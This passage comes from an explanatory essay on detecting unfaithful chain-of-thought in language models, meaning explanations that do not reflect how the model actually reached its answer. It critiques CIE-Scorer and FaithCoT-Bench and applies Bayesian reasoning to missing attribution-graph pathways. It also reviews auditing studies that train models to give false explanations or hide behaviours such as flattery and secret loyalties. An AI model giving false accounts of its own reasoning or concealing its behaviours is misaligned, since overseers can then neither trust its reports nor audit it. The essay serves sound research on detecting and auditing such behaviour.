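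This sounds like a direct comparison of what the model said with what it did, but Shen and colleagues train the distance to agree with human labels. If s is the distance and y is 1 for reasoning that people labelled unfaithful and 0 otherwise, training minimizes

(1 − y) × s + y × max(0, m − s)

where m is the smallest distance that unfaithful reasoning should have. If m is 1, a distance of 0.4 costs 0.4 for faithful reasoning and 0.6 for unfaithful reasoning. Training adjusts both networks until faithful examples have small distances and unfaithful ones have large distances. A large distance on a new example therefore means that it resembles reasoning that people labelled unfaithful. At no point does CIE-Scorer identify a reason in the text and look for its counterpart in the graph.

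The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author. It includes more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models on questions about logic (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). The results below are for reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of unfaithful examples a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Faithful-Judge is a language model that is given only the question, reasoning and answer.

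| Dataset | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | CIE-Scorer, F1 | CRV, accuracy | Faithful-Judge, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0 | 60.8 | ran out of memory | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0 | 72.8 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 | 79.7 | ran out of memory | 79.2 |

The CIE-Scorer paper compares its method with eleven others, including a language-model judge, several methods that edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, and CRV. In the main results, CIE-Scorer beats all of them on every dataset. A second table gives accuracies of 78.0 for AQuA and 77.0 for HLE-Bio, the reverse of the main results. That table's column headings are probably swapped, since the improvements described in the paper's text match the main results.

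A bigger problem is that the comparison omits Faithful-Judge, the best method overall in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Without access to the model's internals, Faithful-Judge does far better than CIE-Scorer on LogicQA, a little worse on TruthfulQA and AQuA, and about equally well on HLE-Bio. The CIE-Scorer paper also gives an accuracy of 71.6 on AQuA for a method that adds mistakes to the reasoning, whereas *FaithCoT-Bench* reports 81.6. If 81.6 is right, that method was more accurate than CIE-Scorer on AQuA.

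However, the two papers may not have tested on the same examples. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports that 22% of Llama's AQuA answers contain unfaithful reasoning. If F1 measures success at finding unfaithful examples, CIE-Scorer's accuracy of 77.0 and F1 of 72.8 imply that it correctly flagged about 31% of all the examples as unfaithful. That is impossible if only 22% were unfaithful, so either its test set contained a larger share of unfaithful reasoning or its F1 was calculated differently. On the benchmark's full set of these answers, a program that called every example faithful would be right about 78% of the time, so accuracy alone is little evidence that a method can detect unfaithful reasoning.

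The graphs seem to improve CIE-Scorer's accuracy, which fell by 7 to 13 points, depending on the dataset, without the network that encodes them. CIE-Scorer also traced 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV and performed better on both datasets that CRV could complete. But its graphs leave out most of the tokens by design, so a pathway missing from one of them would be very weak evidence that the model lacks that pathway.

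### What the human labels record

The annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* could not observe whether a reason had influenced an answer. The paper describes the model's internal reasoning path as unobservable and uses signs in the text as a substitute. Two experts read each question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and judged whether the reasoning looked genuine. They discussed disagreements and discarded cases they could not resolve. Their final agreement was high, but it shows only that they read the text the same way.

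The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, found in 24% of the unfaithful cases. The second most common, at 20%, was an explanation that focused on the chosen answer and neglected the alternatives. In one TruthfulQA example, asked which ethnic group loves dancing, the model chose an option about the Irish over the correct answer, that there is no ethnic group in which everyone loves dancing. The annotators wrote that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They may have been right, but they inferred the cause from the text of the explanation.

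A model that jumps to a conclusion in its text may also have jumped to it internally, in which case the text accurately describes a poor method. It is more worrying if annotators label unfaithful reasoning as faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't skip steps or contradict itself, so an annotator using these criteria would probably have called it faithful. The reasoning that produced 0.8 from the user's hint could easily have passed too. A detector that agreed perfectly with the labels might therefore miss the best-known examples of unfaithful reasoning.

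A detector can also succeed because its graphs are incomplete. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, annotators labelled 38% of the reasoning on hard LogicQA questions unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones. On HLE-Bio, the share rose from 20% for familiar kinds of question to 74% for unfamiliar kinds. Transcoders also tend to make larger errors on unusual input. A classifier that called reasoning unfaithful whenever error nodes dominated the graph could therefore score well, because unfamiliar questions lead to both large errors and reasoning that annotators label unfaithful. Yet a stated reason could easily have acted through those error nodes without leaving a visible path. Nobody has shown that CIE-Scorer works this way, but its accuracy can't rule it out.

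Detectors can predict the same labels without using attribution graphs. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a detector that translates the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. It then tracks how these words change across layers and as the reasoning proceeds. On the four *FaithCoT-Bench* datasets and a fifth, BonaFide, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.9% for a Qwen3 model and 73.7% for Llama 3.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful examples, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%.

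Much simpler methods sometimes came close to VERITAS. For Qwen3 on AQuA, a classifier that used only the activations on the last token of the reasoning scored 73.0%, compared with 76.5% for VERITAS. Wang and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning shifted early from words about the question towards words for explaining and reporting. We can't tell from the labels whether this shift reflects a real difference in how the model reasoned or the style that led annotators to call the reasoning unfaithful.

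*FaithCoT-Bench* leaves it to future work to check whether its signs in the text match the model's actual decision process, using methods such as circuit analysis. Using its labels to validate a circuit-based detector assumes the match that circuit analysis was supposed to check. To test whether a missing pathway shows that a stated reason played no causal role, researchers would need examples where they had established, by intervention or by building the model themselves, whether the reason contributed. They could then count how often the graph had no pathway for a reason that did contribute.

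## How much a missing pathway should change one's belief

A missing pathway is some evidence that the stated reason had no causal role. As with a negative result on a medical test, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the graph misses reasons that did contribute to the answer.

### From a missing pathway to a probability

Let d be the chance that a graph shows the pathway when the reason was active, and f the chance that it seems to show one when the reason was idle. The pathway is then missing with probability 1 − d for an active reason and 1 − f for an idle one. By Bayes' rule, a missing pathway multiplies the odds that the reason was idle by

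(1 − f) / (1 − d).

Suppose that of 200 stated reasons, 100 are idle and 100 are active, and that the graphs never show a false pathway (f = 0). If the graphs show the pathway for only a quarter of the active reasons (d = 0.25), it is missing for all 100 idle reasons and 75 active ones. Idle reasons then account for 100 of the 175 missing pathways, or 57%.

| d | Idle reasons with no pathway | Active reasons with no pathway | Odds of idleness multiplied by | Probability that the reason was idle |
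|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 75 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 91% |

Someone who began at 50% and wanted to be 95% sure would need graphs that find about 95% of active reasons.

A missing pathway is weaker evidence still if graphs sometimes show false pathways, as Olah's toy transcoder, which memorized an input, would have done. Suppose a graph shows a pathway from the stated reason with probability d = 0.5 when the reason played a causal role, and f = 0.2 when it didn't. A missing pathway then multiplies the odds that the reason played no role by 1.6. Starting from even odds, that makes the probability 62%, compared with 67% if there were no false pathways. If f equals d, a missing pathway is not evidence either way.

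The starting probability also matters. If a reader thinks a reason has a 20% chance of being idle, a missing pathway raises this to 33% when d is 0.5 and to 71% when d is 0.9. For the carried 1, a higher starting probability is reasonable, because models learn to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Someone who starts at 80% for that reason and has a graph with d = 0.5 ends at 89%, with most of that confidence coming from the argument about training.

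Readers can easily overestimate d because finding a pathway requires four steps to succeed. The transcoder has to capture the consideration, the graph has to be able to display the route, the nodes have to survive pruning, and the reader has to recognize them. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the previous ones have, d is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and a reader who started out 50% confident that the reason played no causal role should end up 63% confident. If the reason acted only by directing attention, d is zero in a graph with frozen attention patterns.

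Tracing more graphs helps only if their misses are independent. Suppose ten graphs for similar prompts all lack the pathway, and each had a 50% chance of missing an active reason. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten would miss an active reason is about 1 in 1,000, and the reason almost certainly played no causal role. But if the graphs miss the reason because the transcoder has no feature for it, they will all miss it. Ten graphs then double the odds that it played no role, just as one graph would.

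Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result if the treatments differed by enough to matter to doctors. Its investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. At the usual threshold, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. In the notation above, d and f were both about 0.05, so the result multiplied the odds of a medically important difference by about 0.95/0.95 = 1 and should not have changed anyone's belief about whether there was one.

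Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, yet the combined data showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Counting the other 19 trials as evidence against the drugs would have been a serious mistake. Doctors were slow to recognize the treatment's value partly because so many trials had seemed negative.

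### Why a quarter of prompts and half of poems are not values of d

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts and found features for a planned rhyme in half of poems. Neither figure is an estimate of d, though both look like detection rates for attribution graphs.

The quarter is a share of all the prompts they tried, whereas d is a share of cases in which a particular reason is known to have been active. Satisfying insight also differs from finding that reason, since a graph could explain most of an answer but miss the reason, or be confusing overall but contain a clear pathway from it.

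The figure for poems is closer to a detection rate, but the other half may include poems for which Claude 3.5 Haiku never planned a rhyme. If p is the share of poems with planning, and false detections are negligible, then

p × d = 0.5.

Very different combinations fit this equation:

| Share of poems with planning | d | Chance that the model did not plan, if no planning features appear |
|---|---|---|
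| 100% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% |

The half-of-poems figure is therefore compatible with any conclusion about a poem whose graph shows no plan. To choose between the rows, researchers need a way to detect planning without using the transcoder.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) offers a partial solution by training probes, simple predictors that read the model's activations, to guess the rhyming word before the model writes the line. In Gemma 3 models, probes at the line break did better than probes at the first word of the new line, and the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so its success does not prove that the model planned the rhyme.

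It is also plausible that models sometimes do not plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning, activating features for the end of a rhyming line only as they approach it. That result does not show what Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the other half of the poems.

Lindsey and colleagues considered using their method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They wrote that finding no problem would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance that they had missed a problem. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and uses a method that would detect the danger 30% of the time. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 7%.

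### How often tools miss what researchers planted

When researchers train a mechanism into a model, they can check whether a tool finds it. In *Pando*, the experiment closest to the problem of stated reasons, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. For instance, a model might use a car's listed attributes to decide whether to buy it. A third of the models learned to follow their answer with a true explanation, and another third with a false explanation that cited only information the rule did not use. The rest received no training in explanation.

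A separate language model then received ten decisions, along with the output of one interpretability tool, and produced a guess at the rule. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that this guess predicted correctly.

| Information available | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
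| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to score how much each piece of information affected the decision, helped in every condition. Circuit tracing had no reliable benefit. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use graphs to expose false reasons, but it does not measure d, because the language model may have overlooked pathways that were in the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues also used existing Gemma-2-2B transcoders, which were not trained on the new rules and may have captured them poorly.

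Researchers could use the same models to measure d and f. They would count how often a graph contains a pathway from the cited information, both for true explanations, where that information was active, and for false ones, where it should have been idle. The results would apply to simple rules in a small model, but they would include a measured detection rate for reasons that a model gives after its answer.

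Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested three methods on 16 small networks with known connections. On average, the methods recovered 30%, 40% and 49% of the true connections, and most of their errors were missed connections rather than false ones. If a method found each connection with an independent probability of 49%, it would recover a full two-connection pathway only 24% of the time.

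The rates behind these averages also vary widely between networks. In one network, all three methods missed every connection, and in another, each found three out of four. These methods look for connections between whole components of a network over many prompts, so their rates do not apply directly to attribution graphs. But the variation suggests that an average d may be inaccurate for a particular stated reason.

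A method can also reproduce a behaviour well while missing much of the known mechanism. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested several methods on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about two people with the right name. The three best recovered 60–67% of the attention heads researchers had previously identified, although all three scored perfectly on a test of whether restoring their circuit restored the behaviour. Another method recovered none of these heads because it chose mostly MLP layers.

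A faithfulness score is also not a safe way to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in language models. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Someone who wants to know d therefore has to measure it rather than infer it from a completeness or faithfulness score.

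Rare considerations are probably the hardest to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder they tested recovered 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered nearly all of them.

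Transcoders may behave differently, and real activations are not random mixtures of features. But if the pattern holds, d could be high for a reason such as "the question is about medicine" and very low for an unusual drug interaction. People are also more likely to want to check a specific reason like the drug interaction.

### Detection rates that depend on how the behaviour was planted

Planted behaviours are useful for measuring d, but they may be easier or harder to find than behaviours that arise in ordinary training. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders helped little.

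The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Tools that inspect a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that differences between training methods did not carry over consistently to other behaviours, tools or models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

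Researchers also need to check that a model shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did, and only seven passed. If researchers had counted the other six as positive controls, they could have blamed a tool for missing behaviours that hardly ever occurred.

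### Measuring d for the reason in question

The best controls therefore involve the same kind of reason as the one under investigation, in the same model and with the same transcoder. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic other than penicillin and gives the patient's penicillin allergy as the reason. Researchers can write many pairs of medical prompts that differ only in whether the patient has the allergy. If the model recommends penicillin without the allergy and another drug with it, the allergy drove the answer, and the pair can serve as a positive control. Researchers then trace a graph for the answer given with the allergy in each of these pairs, and d is the share of graphs in which they find a pathway from the allergy to the answer.

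To estimate f, researchers also need cases in which the model cites the allergy but the allergy played no causal role. They could use infections that doctors would not treat with penicillin anyway and check that removing the allergy leaves the recommendation unchanged. This check is imperfect because the allergy may still have contributed through a redundant pathway. Models trained to give false explanations, like those in *Pando*, would provide clearer examples.

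The person searching the graphs should not know which cases are active and which are idle. Someone who knows that the allergy mattered will look harder for it and may stretch a vague label to fit. Researchers should therefore shuffle the cases and set the search rules in advance, including which features count, how much to prune and when to stop. Lindsey and colleagues took one such precaution by labelling and grouping their features before measuring the effects of interventions. They also say their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and was made without preregistered hypotheses or a blinded comparison.

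The controls should also be about as strong as the suspected reason. A reason that reverses a recommendation is probably easier to find than one that changes its probability by 5 percentage points. If all the controls have large effects, the estimate of d will be too high for reasons with small effects. Researchers should decide on the smallest effect that would matter and include controls near that size.

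With few positive controls, the detection rate d is very uncertain. If a search finds the pathway in 18 of 20 controls, the estimate of d is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. With even prior odds and no false pathways, the probability that a stated reason with no detected pathway played no causal role could be anything from 76% to 99%.

If the search finds the pathway in every control, researchers can use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* applies to questions about absence. When an event never occurs in n cases, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. With no misses in 30 controls, the miss rate could be as high as 10%, so the detection rate, d, could be as low as 0.9. Researchers would need 60 controls without a miss to support a d of at least 0.95.

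*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a more informative negative result. Jacopin tested whether four small open models plan rhymes at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. A search of the active features found no sign of such planning. Jacopin then injected features for a different rhyming word at the line break. The injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, so the intervention clearly affected the model, but it did not change the rhyme.

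The features might still have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin repeated the test without a transcoder, replacing all the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin reports that the design could detect an effect of 1.4%, so the test could have missed a smaller one. These models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Jacopin does not think the result refutes the original finding.

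### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

Researchers can also test directly whether changing the fact behind a reason changes the answer. A conventional significance test is poorly suited to showing that the change has no effect. It starts from the assumption of no effect, and a small or noisy experiment will often fail to reject that assumption even when it is false.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends several alternatives, including equivalence testing. In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and reject that assumption only if the data rule it out. In the usual version, they choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points in either direction, and check whether the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely within it.

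Suppose a model recommends a drug in 90% of runs when the prompt mentions an allergy and in 89% when it does not. The same difference supports different conclusions depending on the number of runs:

| Runs for each prompt | 90% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.1 to 8.1 | The effect could be large enough to matter |
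| 1,000 | −1.3 to 3.3 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |

A significance test would find no significant difference with 100 runs but would find one with 10,000. A careless reader might conclude from the first result that the allergy played no causal role, or from the second that it was important. The equivalence test avoids both mistakes.

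Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because almost any result will pass if they can widen it afterward. The right margin also depends on the purpose. Five points might be acceptable for a soup recipe but far too many for a decision about whether to report a crime.

An equivalence test can support the claim that a reason's net effect on the answer is too small to matter, but not the claim that the reason contributed along no path. For claims of no effect at all, Halsey suggests likelihood ratios or Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit each hypothesis. The factor (1 − f)/(1 − d) is a likelihood ratio, and researchers can calculate it only after measuring how often their graphs miss an active reason.
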